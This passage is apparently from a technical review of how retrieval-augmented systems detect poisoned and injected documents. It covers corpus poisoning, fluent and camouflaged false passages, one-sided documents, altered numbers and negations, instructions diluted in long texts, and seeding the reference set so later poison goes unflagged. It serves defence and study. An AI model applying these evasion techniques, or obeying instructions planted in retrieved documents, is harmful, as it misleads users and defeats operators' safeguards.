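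Their planted texts were also closer to the users' questions than they needed to be. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the texts still reached the top two about 80% of the time in most of the set-ups. An adversary can therefore move a text somewhat away from the question and towards the clean documents.

There is always a point in the embedding space where a poisoned text would be retrieved and still pass the detector. Any clean document in the top k occupies such a point, since a new text with the same embedding would also rank highly and its nearest distance would be zero. The adversary still has to write a false text that lands at or near that point, which is difficult only if changing a text's claim noticeably changes its embedding. The film-review results in Xiao and Fan's benchmark suggest that with many encoders it doesn't.

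The upper limit assumes cosine retrieval. A system that ranks by dot product, as Xian and colleagues' did, also favours long vectors. Suppose the question and a clean document both have length 1 and are 60° apart, so their dot product is 0.50. A poisoned document of length 2 at an angle of 75° has a dot product of 0.52 and ranks higher, although its direction is further from the question. The detector scales all vectors to length 1, so it would measure the larger angle. Cosine and dot product give identical rankings when the encoder outputs unit vectors. Keyword search and reranking also make rank less dependent on angle. The Contriever and MedCPT figures therefore illustrate the geometry but aren't strict limits for the systems that Xian and colleagues tested.

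### The same attacks in two corpora

The same text can be an outlier in one corpus and ordinary in another, depending on the topics each covers. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared two corpora embedded with the same OpenAI encoder: 67,941 questions and answers about computer security from Stack Exchange, and 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. The planted texts came in pairs and dealt with bypassing authentication, extracting data from databases and overriding a language model's instructions.

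One of the detectors scores each document by its cosine distance from the centroid, the average of all embeddings in the corpus. Thornton gives the best F1 that each detector achieved at any threshold. F1 falls when a detector misses injected documents and when it flags clean ones:

F1 = 2 × (injected documents flagged) / (all injected documents + all flagged documents).

| Signal | Best F1, Wikipedia | Best F1, security |
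|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Documents that the system often retrieves together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Share of retrievals that come from sensitive queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

All four signals did worse on the security corpus. Thornton attributes this to words such as "bypass" and "injection", which are rare in an encyclopedia but normal on a security forum, so an attack that uses them resembles ordinary posts.

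Wikipedia covers so many subjects that most genuine articles are also far from the centroid, so an unusual one is hard to spot by centroid distance. A nearest-neighbour search might find few Wikipedia articles that resemble instructions for disabling a login check, but it would find plenty of similar posts on the security forum. The gap between the two corpora would therefore probably remain with the nearest-neighbour score, but Thornton didn't test it.

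The F1 values are low even on Wikipedia, partly because injected documents were so rare. Thornton calls the detection results exploratory and doesn't state how many injected documents they cover. The detection rates in the paper are 16.7%, 66.7% and 100%, all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six. If so, the F1 of 0.182 on Wikipedia could mean that the detector caught all six and flagged 54 genuine articles, a false positive rate of 0.06%, or that it caught one and flagged four genuine articles. On the security corpus, the F1 of 0.014 could mean that it caught all six and flagged about 845 genuine posts, or that it caught one and flagged about 136. A figure in the paper shows near-perfect separation on Wikipedia and near-random separation on the security corpus, which fits the detector catching all six on Wikipedia and only one on the security corpus.

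The word-rarity results for the security corpus are inconsistent. Thornton reports that this detector caught two thirds of the injected documents at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which means about 68 false alarms. With six injected documents, the F1 would be 8/78, or about 0.10, which is ten times the reported maximum F1. More injected documents would increase the mismatch. The direction of the difference between the corpora is plausible, but its size is unreliable.

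Thornton got the best results from a measure of how the system retrieves a document, the query pattern differential:

QPD = (retrievals for sensitive queries) / (retrievals for sensitive queries + retrievals for ordinary queries).

A document that the system retrieved nine times for sensitive queries and once for ordinary ones scores 0.9. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, this measure caught two thirds of the injected documents on Wikipedia and one sixth on the security corpus. It needs a history of queries, so it can't screen a document when it is added, and someone has to decide which queries are sensitive. A genuine guide to emergency password resets might also score high.

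In a pure vector search, retrieval depends only on a document's embedding and the queries. A false text with almost the same embedding as a genuine one would therefore appear in almost the same results and have about the same QPD. QPD adds information about what users ask, but not about whether the document is true.

In two smaller experiments, a planted text's success depended closely on the corpus around it. In one, Thornton planted 25 pairs in a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles. Every pair was retrieved for its target question, but the planted texts also appeared for at least 92% of harmless queries on average, probably because the sample had little else on security. In the other, Thornton tested attacks on a corpus of 156,777 documents from a network security company. The system retrieved none of the three attacks written for other corpora, but ranked all three written for this corpus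 first or second. For the first three, the encoder had changed as well as the corpus, so the subject matter may not be the only reason they failed. Still, an attacker who has to match the corpus to get retrieved will also tend to reduce the distance that the detector measures.

### Detection of fluent and camouflaged texts

Thornton's texts contained attack instructions. Two other papers from 2026 describe poisoned texts that give false answers to factual questions and are written to be hard to notice. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes fluent passages that stay on the question's subject and make a false claim. Qian planted one such passage per question among 361,000 passages for Natural Questions. The passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, endorsed the false answer for 57.5%, as judged by GPT-4.

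Qian ran the same detectors on these texts and on three earlier attacks. Zhong and colleagues' attack produces nearly meaningless strings, while GASLITE (2025) is also designed to keep its text fluent. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so garbled text has high perplexity.

| Detector | Zhong and colleagues' strings | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
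| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

Mahalanobis distance was the weakest of the three detectors on the garbled strings and the strongest on the fluent texts, but Qian doesn't report its false positive rate. If it flagged 5% of clean documents, its AUROC would be about 0.80, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. If it flagged about 30% of them, it would be no better than chance. The perplexity result is easier to interpret because the 95th percentile for clean passages is 48.6, so a threshold of 50 flags slightly under 5% of them. It catches 8.7% of the poisoned ones, which is only slightly better than chance.

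The 58.9% figure for PoisonedRAG is also far below the detection rate of over 95% that Xian and colleagues report for the same attack with their version of Mahalanobis distance. They used clean documents chosen for the protected questions, whereas Qian doesn't specify the reference documents. The planted texts may differ too. Both results are for Mahalanobis distance, so the nearest-neighbour score could do better or worse.

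People also had trouble detecting Qian's SilentRetrieval texts. Ten annotators rated 150 documents of each type. Based on their combined ratings, they marked 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval texts as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 83.3% of Zhong and colleagues' strings. The difference between the SilentRetrieval texts and genuine passages is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but with so few documents it could still be real.

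*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned documents that mix false content with harmless content and avoid repeating the question. Their embeddings had a smaller average distance to benign documents than those of three earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG. They were also more spread out from one another than PoisonedRAG's, which makes them harder to find with filters that look for clusters but doesn't affect a score that compares each text only with clean documents. Closeness to benign documents does matter for such a score, but Jung and colleagues averaged over pairs of documents, and a text can have a low average distance to a group without being near any one member.

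They didn't test a detector with a clean corpus. Their closest test used an Isolation Forest, fitted separately to the five documents that the system retrieved for each query. It always removed the two most unusual ones, so if all five were poisoned, three still reached the model. Jung and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded despite this filter, not how many poisoned documents it caught. They also tested a filter that removes any document containing text very similar to the question. The table gives success rates with the language model Qwen3-8B and ten planted documents per question:

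| Question set | Isolation Forest, question left out | Isolation Forest, question added | Question filter, question left out | Question filter, question added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.1% | 78.2% | 77.2% | 9.4% |
| Natural Questions | 44.3% | 74.3% | 40.4% | 6.1% |
| MS MARCO | 23.0% | 71.6% | 26.1% | 10.2% |

Leaving the question out of the poisoned text barely reduced the attack's success on HotpotQA, but on MS MARCO it lowered the success rate under the Isolation Forest by 49 percentage points. The triangle inequality suggests a possible reason. A text without the question is usually further from it, which makes it harder to outrank clean passages that are close to the question. HotpotQA's questions combine facts from several articles, so a single genuine passage may match only part of the question and be easier for a planted one to outrank. Jung and colleagues didn't test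 this explanation.

The results aren't limited to old or small models. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded for 75.7% of HotpotQA questions under the Isolation Forest.

The CamoDocs texts read badly, however. Their average perplexity under GPT-2 was about 401, even after a step meant to improve readability. Using the same model, Qian measured averages of 28.4 for genuine passages and 32.4 for SilentRetrieval texts. The two papers used different collections, but a gap this large suggests that a perplexity check would catch many CamoDocs texts, even when they are close to benign documents in embedding space. Adding such a check to a distance score would help against texts like these, but very little against texts like Qian's.

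### Accurate but one-sided documents

Poisoned documents can be factually accurate. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted accurate documents that argue for only one side of a controversial issue. They used 210 questions on 42 topics and a store of 51,898 documents, which already contained arguments for and against each position. For each topic, they added two to seven documents supporting the position to one copy of the store and the same number opposing it to another. Two annotators checked 252 of the 588 planted documents and, after review, judged all 252 to be verifiable from their sources and clearly one-sided.

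The system gave the model the five documents that best matched each question. A second model then classified the answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1). The table shows the averages with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the answers:

| Planted share of the topic's pro and con documents | Average stance, supporting documents planted | Average stance, opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
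| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A model may already lean to one side on some of these issues, so a single average doesn't isolate the effect of the planted documents. The difference between the two stores is more informative because the model and the questions are the same in both. At the highest share, which corresponds to 294 planted documents or 0.6% of the whole store, the difference is 0.70 on a scale from −1 to +1. Three of the models in a further test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, also followed the planted documents in both directions, although Gemma's shift towards opposition was only −0.095.

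Yang and colleagues argue that outlier detection may miss the planted documents because they are accurate and cover the same topics as the clean ones. This is likely, but the paper doesn't test it. It reports average nearest-neighbour cosine similarities of 0.772 and 0.798 (distances of 0.228 and 0.202), but each compares documents only with others in the same group. A detector would need the distance from each planted document to the nearest clean one, which can't be inferred from these figures because two equally compact groups can be far apart or overlap completely.

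Even if some planted documents had unusual embeddings, the score would not measure what makes them harmful. An accurate article in favour of a policy is a legitimate addition to the store, which already had genuine articles that were just as one-sided. The harm comes from the balance of the documents that reach the model together. Scoring each document separately can't detect an imbalance, and neither can perfect fact-checking.

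Yang and colleagues' remedy balances the documents after retrieval. A classifier labels the 20 best-matching documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system passes two supporting, two opposing and one neutral document to the model. If a group has too few, the system searches down to the 50th result. It also instructs the model to weigh both sides. When the share of planted documents was highest, the remedy moved the average stance from +0.373 to +0.024 in one store and from −0.325 to +0.019 in the other.

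The method doesn't require knowing which documents an adversary planted, but it does require a classifier that identifies each document's position on the question. Yang and colleagues trained their classifier specifically to tell support from opposition, yet most of its errors confused the two. Equal quotas also suit only questions that are open to debate. If a question has a correct answer, reserving two of five places for the opposite view would give a planted falsehood more places than it could get by similarity alone.

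## Small changes to genuine documents

An adversary can also take a genuine document and change one fact or add a short instruction. Because most of the text is unchanged, the document's embedding stays close to the clean corpus.

### Copies with one altered fact

Suppose the clean corpus contains a leaflet that says "Take 5 mg once a day", and an adversary adds a copy that says 50 mg. The copy's nearest clean neighbour is the original, so with k = 1 its score is the tiny distance between them. With a larger k, the original is one of the copy's k nearest neighbours, so the copy's score is about the distance from the original to its (k − 1)-th neighbour. In leave-one-out calibration, the original's score is the distance to its k-th neighbour, which is at least as large. The false copy therefore looks about as normal as the original, or more so, and usually more normal than a genuine leaflet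 on a new drug.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small open-source encoder on 8,327 passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises. A language model wrote two versions of each passage: a near-copy with one altered fact, and a rewrite in different words that was meant to keep all the facts. The average embedding distance from the original was 0.008 for the altered copy and 0.173 for the rewrite. The altered copy was closer in 99.6% of cases. The rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals, which accounts for part of the gap. But even in the quarter of cases with the least added text, the rewrite was on average 0.12 further away than the altered copy.

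Adeola then trained the encoder to put the rewrite closer to the original than the altered copy, and the share of cases in which it did so rose from 0.4% to 29%. Even much better training wouldn't make the nearest-neighbour score flag the copy. The encoder would have to put the copy further from the original than most genuine new documents are from their nearest neighbours, even though the copy differs from the original in only one fact and a new document usually differs from its neighbours in many.

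### Numbers, names and negation

Changing the numbers in a document hardly moves its embedding. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) altered numbers in 12 passages written in the style of US government guidance, producing 174 pairs of original and altered text. The mean distance within a pair was 0.0011 with one encoder and 0.0021 with another, and the largest was 0.024. For 100 pairs from real publications of the US tax authority, the mean was 0.0004. With the first encoder, the size of the change made no difference to the mean distance, which was 0.0011 both for numbers changed by less than 1% and for numbers that more than doubled. Raising one tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 moved the embedding by only 0.0002.

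Patil also offers a proof that embeddings can't reflect such changes. The proof covers only encoders that average their token vectors, and it leaves out the effect of a changed number on the vectors of the surrounding words, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof. In a separate test, a baseline that relied on embedding similarity blocked 79 of 430 altered tax passages. Because the altered and original passages have nearly the same embeddings, it would presumably have blocked a similar share of the originals.

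Even when the number makes up much of the text, encoders represent its value poorly. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "5 meters". The encoders averaged 68% accuracy at identifying which of two quantities was closer to a third, and the best reached 75%. Guessing would score 50%. Two widely used encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", probably because the first two share a decimal point and a final 5. Newer and larger encoders weren't clearly better.

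Retrieval doesn't reliably favour the correct number either. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen encoders on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the encoders put the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time. Accuracy was 62% for decimals such as 0.8 and no better than chance for four-digit integers. So if a store contains both a true and a false figure, ranking by similarity to the question will often put the false one first.

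Changed names are somewhat easier to detect than other one-word changes. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) found that replacing a proper noun reduced similarity more than replacing any other kind of word in several hundred German and French sentences. The shift would still be small in a long passage.

Encoders treat a negated sentence roughly like a loose paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1, and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. When the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in 52% of cases, averaged over the encoders. For ratings above 0.8, the share was 23%. The negation of "Polar bear DNA may help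 fight obesity" was only 0.03 to 0.07 from the original, depending on the encoder. The shift can be smaller in longer sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "not" to a long sentence about research grants moves its embedding by 0.02, while two affirmative versions of the sentence that differ by two words are 0.04 apart.

The problem also occurs with unintentional errors. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) used embeddings to check language models' answers against their source documents. The method caught 94% of artificially created false answers with no false positives. On three collections of real errors by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, however, its false positive rates were 50%, 88% and 100%.

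### A short instruction in a long document

The effect of an added instruction depends mainly on how much of the text it makes up. As an idealisation, suppose that a document's embedding is the average of its parts' embeddings, weighted by length. Let h be the unit vector of the genuine text and u that of the instruction, and suppose that they are at right angles, as in the argument about planted questions earlier. If the instruction makes up a share w of the tokens, the embedding of the whole is

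(1 − w) · h + w · u,

and its cosine distance from h is

1 − (1 − w) / √( (1 − w)² + w² ).

If 20 of a document's 500 tokens are injected, the injected share w is 0.04. The cosine between the original and modified embeddings is 0.96 / 0.9608 = 0.9991, so the cosine distance is about 0.0009. If 20 of 50 tokens are injected, w is 0.4, the cosine is 0.6 / 0.721 = 0.832, and the distance is about 0.17. When w is small, the distance is roughly w²/2, so putting the same instruction in a document twice as long cuts the distance to about a quarter. The instruction would have to make up about half the text to move the embedding by 0.3.

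If the genuine part is a copy of a clean document, this shift is also the highest score the new document can get with k = 1. If the genuine part is new, it already has some distance from the clean corpus, say 0.20. If the instruction is also at right angles to the nearest clean document, the new document's cosine with that clean document is 0.80 times the cosine computed above. Adding the instruction then raises the score from 0.20 to 0.2007 in the 500-token document and to 0.33 in the 50-token document.

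### Why real encoders give early text more weight

An encoder computes each token's vector in the context of the others, so an inserted instruction also changes the vectors of the words around it. Some encoders then average the token vectors to get the document's embedding, while others use the vector of a single token.

Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tried to reconstruct each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. With the best weights for each document, the sum explained 88% of the variation on average, so it is a fair approximation. The weights tended to be larger for earlier sentences, even after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so the cause isn't just that people put important points first.

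Lee and colleagues also inserted meaningless placeholder text amounting to 20% of the document. The table compares the resulting shifts with the idealisation, grouping encoders by how they represent word order:

| Encoder | Shift with insertion at the start | Shift with insertion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Idealisation | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Absolute position vectors | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| Rotary position encoding | 0.181 | 0.032 |
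| Linear attention biases | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The same placeholder text moved a document's embedding three to nineteen times as far when added at the start as when added at the end. The text was mock Latin, so the exact figures may not apply to an instruction in ordinary English.

Later studies found the same tendency in newer encoders by testing how well they retrieve passages whose answers come early or late. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 85 to 71 for OpenAI's larger encoder when the answer began after the first 500 characters instead of within the first 100. For voyage-3-large, a commercial encoder, it fell only from 90 to 87. *PosIR* (2026) found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B is extremely sensitive to the first words of a text, but NV-Embed-v2 favours the end instead.

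Lee and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, because software usually shortens long training texts by cutting off the end. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) cites evidence that architecture alone can't explain the bias, and that it is stronger in encoders trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and passages, than in Contriever, which was trained without labelled questions. An operator can measure the bias by adding a harmless off-topic sentence at the start, middle or end of some clean documents and comparing the scores.

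Truncation can also hide part of a document completely. The popular encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off its input at 256 tokens by default (Ronchetti, 2026, *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*). With 800-token chunks, the last 544 tokens would have no effect on the score.

Dilution depends on the kind of text surrounding an injection as well as its length. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a classifier trained to recognise injections on instructions surrounded by 600 characters of other text. The average score was 0.600 in neutral padding but 0.007 in a coherent document. A classifier score isn't an embedding distance, but the result is a reason to test detectors with realistic documents instead of filler.

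### Scoring smaller pieces

An operator can counter dilution by dividing each document into short windows and scoring each window separately. The document's score is usually the highest window score. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does this with a trained classifier and overlapping windows of 512 tokens, so the result doesn't depend on where in a web page the injection is. The same approach works with nearest-neighbour scores, and a reviewer can use the window scores to see which part of the document to read.

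Windows should overlap. If a boundary cuts a 20-token instruction in half, two neighbouring 50-token windows contain 10 injected tokens each, and each embedding moves by only 0.03 instead of 0.17. Starting a new window every 25 tokens ensures that at least one window contains the whole instruction, but produces about twice as many windows.

The operator also has to divide the clean corpus into windows of the same size. Ronchetti tested a related detector, which compares a language model's internal vectors for a text with those of 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. With short examples, the AUROC for texts of over 1,000 tokens was 0.554, barely above chance. Adding a separate set of longer examples for longer texts raised it to 0.722, and scoring the text at 256-token intervals and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828. These texts contained harmful material throughout, so the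 gain from windows may differ for a single hidden sentence. Averaging the two highest scores reduces the influence of one odd window, but it also weakens the signal from an instruction that affects only one window.

Smaller windows require many more comparisons. If every document in Kumar and Sahaym's store and every new document had 20 windows, an exact search would take 400 times as many multiplications, about 15 billion per new document instead of 37 million.

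The more serious cost is false alarms. If a clean window exceeds the threshold with probability p, and a document has N independent windows, the probability that at least one exceeds it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The table gives the consequences for normally distributed window scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Windows per document | Clean documents flagged at a threshold of 0.316 | Threshold that flags 1% of clean documents |
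|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.316 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.344 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.364 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.386 |

A threshold calibrated on single windows is therefore far too low for the highest score of a long document. Windows from the same document resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller than in the table, but an operator can't use the formula to calculate how much smaller. The reliable method is to compute each clean document's highest window score, with that whole document left out of the index, and calibrate on those scores. Because the highest score tends to rise with the number of windows, long and short documents need different thresholds. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that its classifier for injected instructions needs thresholds that depend on length.

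The higher threshold cancels part of the benefit of using windows. In the earlier example, the 50-token text with a 20-token instruction scored 0.33. The detector flags that text if it is the only window but misses it if it is one of 20. Smaller windows would make the instruction stand out more, but they would also make ordinary fragments such as "See the table below" look unusual. *PromptLocate* (2025) notes that single words provide too little context to judge, while a sentence can mix genuine and injected text. *LongPIBench* (2026) compared segment sizes for several published detectors. For most of them, larger segments led to more missed injections and fewer false alarms, and no detector kept both rates low.

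Some methods compare sentences with the rest of their own document instead of a clean corpus. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) scores each sentence for how it relates to the user's task and to the other sentences, then removes the outliers and related sentences. A sentence can stand out even if its score would be unremarkable in another document. But because some sentence always has the highest score, the method can remove one even from a harmless document. The paper reports that this hardly affects the model's performance, though one missing sentence could matter a great deal for a dosage instruction.

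Embedding a document in separate windows helps only if the injected text is unusual when read alone. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested trained detectors on instructions hidden in legal contracts. When the instructions were worded like ordinary prompts, most detectors flagged the majority of them in isolation, but as few as 2% inside a contract. When the instructions were in legal language, no usable detector flagged a majority of them even in isolation. Windows could therefore help with the prompt-like instructions but not with the legal ones. They also don't help with altered facts, because a window containing a false drug dose is still close to the original window.

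### Comparing near-duplicates

An altered copy of a genuine document is hard to detect by distance alone because its embedding is so close to the original's, but that closeness also makes the original easy to find. A detector can look up the nearest clean document and, if the distance is very small, compare the two texts word by word. This comparison shows when a dose in a medicine leaflet has been changed from 5 mg to 50 mg, or when an instruction has been added to a copied document of any length.

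*POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes a common duplicate filter that computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each text and removes texts with identical hashes. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so an altered copy passes the filter.

The limit for "very small" depends on the encoder, like any other threshold. A limit of 0.03 would have covered all 174 of Patil's pairs and a typical altered copy in Adeola's test. Setting the limit too high mainly adds computing time, since the word-by-word comparison shows whether one text is a copy of the other.

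The comparison needs the original, so if an adversary replaces a document in the store instead of adding a copy, the operator must have kept the earlier version. The comparison also fails if the adversary rewrites the passage thoroughly. The faithful rewrites in Adeola's test averaged a distance of 0.173 and shared few exact phrases with the originals, and a false rewrite could be just as different.

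Comparing individual claims can detect an altered document even without a close copy of it. Patil's system extracts amounts and percentages, identifies what they refer to, and checks them against figures in other sources. It detected all 430 altered passages from the tax publications and added about 7 milliseconds per document. However, Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, so there was always another passage to contradict the false one. In a test with seven ways of disguising the numbers, the detection rate fell to 69%. The system raised no false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages, but these contained no government figures, so the test didn't measure how often it would flag genuine government figures.

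An exact word search is a useful supplement to embeddings for detecting negation. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) uses one to find medical texts that contradict a claim, because matching phrases such as "no evidence of" often works better than embeddings. A detector that compares near-duplicates can likewise prioritize changes that add or remove "not", alter a number or replace a name.

Most near-duplicates in a real store, such as form letters, copies of the same notice and new editions, are probably harmless. Next year's tax guide is an altered copy of this year's, and its changed figures are the correct ones. Patil's system handles this with a calendar of when US agencies normally announce new figures, and it flags changes made at other times. Few subjects have such a fixed schedule, so for the rest someone has to check the changed words against a source outside the store, though a close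 copy may have only one or two.

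## False alarms and an unreliable reference corpus

A distance score flags documents unlike those in the clean corpus, and most such documents are harmless. If a hospital opens a dental clinic, its first dental leaflets will have no close neighbours in the corpus, however accurate they are. Their scores will stay high until the corpus contains at least k similar texts.

### Legitimate documents that score high

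Language and format can make a document an outlier even when its subject is familiar. A multilingual encoder tends to place a Finnish leaflet near its English equivalent, but usually not as near as a second English leaflet on the same drug. An encoder trained only on English may place the Finnish leaflet almost anywhere. Tables and code contain few full sentences, and a chunk from the middle of a table may lack the headings that explain its numbers. Thornton describes the network security company's documents as full of markdown, code blocks and configuration syntax, and thinks this is one reason why texts written for other corpora failed there. Genuine pages from those manuals could also be outliers in a store of ordinary prose, as could rare formats such as scanned forms with recognition errors.

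Sometimes the operator's own software causes false alarms. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) compared stored vectors with new embeddings of the same passages. The vectors matched exactly when the software embedded the text alone, but adding the title reduced the cosine to between 0.43 and 0.68 for longer passages, a distance of 0.32 to 0.57. If an operator embeds the clean corpus without titles and new documents with them, many genuine documents could exceed the threshold. The operator can detect this mismatch by embedding a few stored documents again and checking that each new vector is at distance 0 from the stored one.

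Manuals full of commands cause false alarms for a different reason: they resemble known attacks. If the store already holds similar manuals, a new one has a low nearest-neighbour score, but Ramakrishnan and Balaji's two-set score can still flag it.

### False positive rates in four corpora

Kumar and Sahaym measured how often a detector flagged clean documents when it was set to flag 1% of them. The detector, Directional Relative Shift, comes from Xian and others and is related to their Mahalanobis detector. It looks for deviations in the directions where clean documents vary least. For each corpus, Kumar and Sahaym calibrated it on clean documents retrieved for 20 questions and tested it on documents retrieved for 40 other questions. They used poisoned texts of the PoisonedRAG type.

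| Corpus | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 3.5% | 30.0% |
| Financial reports | 9.4% | 16.7% |
| Legal contracts | 12.8% | 18.4% |
| General knowledge | 15.4% | 14.6% |

The false positive rate was 3.5 to 15 times the target, even though the calibration documents came from the same corpus. A likely reason is that the test questions led to documents on subjects missing from the calibration set. On general knowledge, the detector flagged clean documents slightly more often than poisoned ones.

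An earlier version of the experiment used only 199 calibration documents for an encoder with 384 dimensions, and the detector flagged between 52% and 98.5% of clean documents, depending on the corpus. This is the failure described earlier for Mahalanobis distance with too few documents. Kumar and Sahaym point out that a larger encoder wouldn't help, because performance depends on the number of calibration documents per dimension.

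Fixed thresholds can transfer even worse. Kumar and Sahaym also tested the first stage of TrustRAG, which removes retrieved passages that are too similar to each other, using the same limits in every domain. It removed 1.4% of clean medical documents but 66.5% of clean financial ones, perhaps because financial reports repeat so much standard wording. Neither detector uses the nearest-neighbour score, so that score's false-alarm rates could differ, but it also depends on how well the clean documents represent new ones.

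### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a store of 1,000,000 documents contains 100 poisoned ones, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 poisoned documents and 49,995 clean ones, so only 0.19% of the flagged documents are poisoned.

In general, if a share π of documents is poisoned, T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the poisoned share of the flagged documents is

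πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, this share depends mostly on how F compares with π. Reducing F from 5% to 0.1% cuts the number of false alarms to about 1,000, but the operator usually has to raise the threshold to get there, which also lowers T. If clean and poisoned scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, T falls from 95% to 58%. The table assumes that a reviewer needs two minutes per document:

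| False positive rate | True positive rate | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% | 1,670 hours |
| 0.1% | 95% (better detector) | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 37 hours |
| 0.1% | 58% (higher threshold) | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% | 35 hours |
| 0.01% | 33% (higher threshold) | 33 | 100 | 25% | 4 hours |

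With F at 5%, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read every flagged document, so the operator can review only a sample or the highest-scoring documents, or pass the flagged documents to another automatic check. With F at 0.1%, one person can read them all in a week. For at least half of the alarms to be real with T at 95%, F would have to be at most 0.0095%. Calibrating a quantile threshold that strict takes at least about 10,500 clean documents.

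Security researchers have known about the problem of false alarms for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives an example in which 1% of traffic is malicious and the system correctly classifies 90% of both malicious and normal traffic, yet about 92% of its alarms are false. The lecture adds that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the system or switch it off.

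The problem is hard to see in benchmarks because such a large share of their documents is poisoned. In Kumar and Sahaym's corpora, the share was 1.5% to 2.3%. At 2%, about 28% of alarms from the detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct, compared with 0.19% in the store of a million documents.

Checking documents as they arrive spreads out the work but doesn't change the proportion of false alarms. With 1,000 new documents a day, a false positive rate of 5% produces 50 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% produces one. Thornton considers fewer than ten alerts a day manageable and estimates 6.8 and 9.7 a day for the two corpora at a rate of 0.01%. Each estimate is the size of the corpus multiplied by the rate, so it applies if the system makes as many checks a day as the store has documents.

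Reviewers also make mistakes. The annotators in Qian's study marked 56.7% of PoisonedRAG texts as suspicious, but only 14.7% of SilentRetrieval texts and 7.3% of genuine passages. At those rates, reviewers checking the 1,095 documents in the table's second row would find 54 of the 95 poisoned ones if these were like PoisonedRAG's, or 14 if they were like SilentRetrieval's. They would also reject 73 genuine documents. Checking each claim against an outside source would probably give better results, but it takes longer than two minutes.

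Legitimate outliers often arrive together, which can make review faster. If the dental clinic uploads 400 leaflets, a reviewer can confirm where they came from and approve them as a group. However, this would also approve any poisoned text that someone had slipped into the batch.

### Planted texts in the reference set

So far the reference set has been clean. An operator who simply declares an existing store trustworthy may include texts that an adversary planted earlier, and these can hide later ones. Suppose a new poisoned text is at distances of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.41 from its three nearest genuine neighbours, and near-copies of it, each at a distance of 0.02, are already in the reference set:

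| Near-copies in the reference set | Nearest distance | Third-nearest distance | Mean of the three nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With k = 1, a single planted text hides every later near-copy. If the score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, k copies hide the next one at any threshold. Fewer copies can be enough, because each one moves the score to a closer genuine neighbour. At a threshold of 0.36, two copies would hide the text even with k = 3. The mean distance is more vulnerable, because a single copy reduces it by a third.

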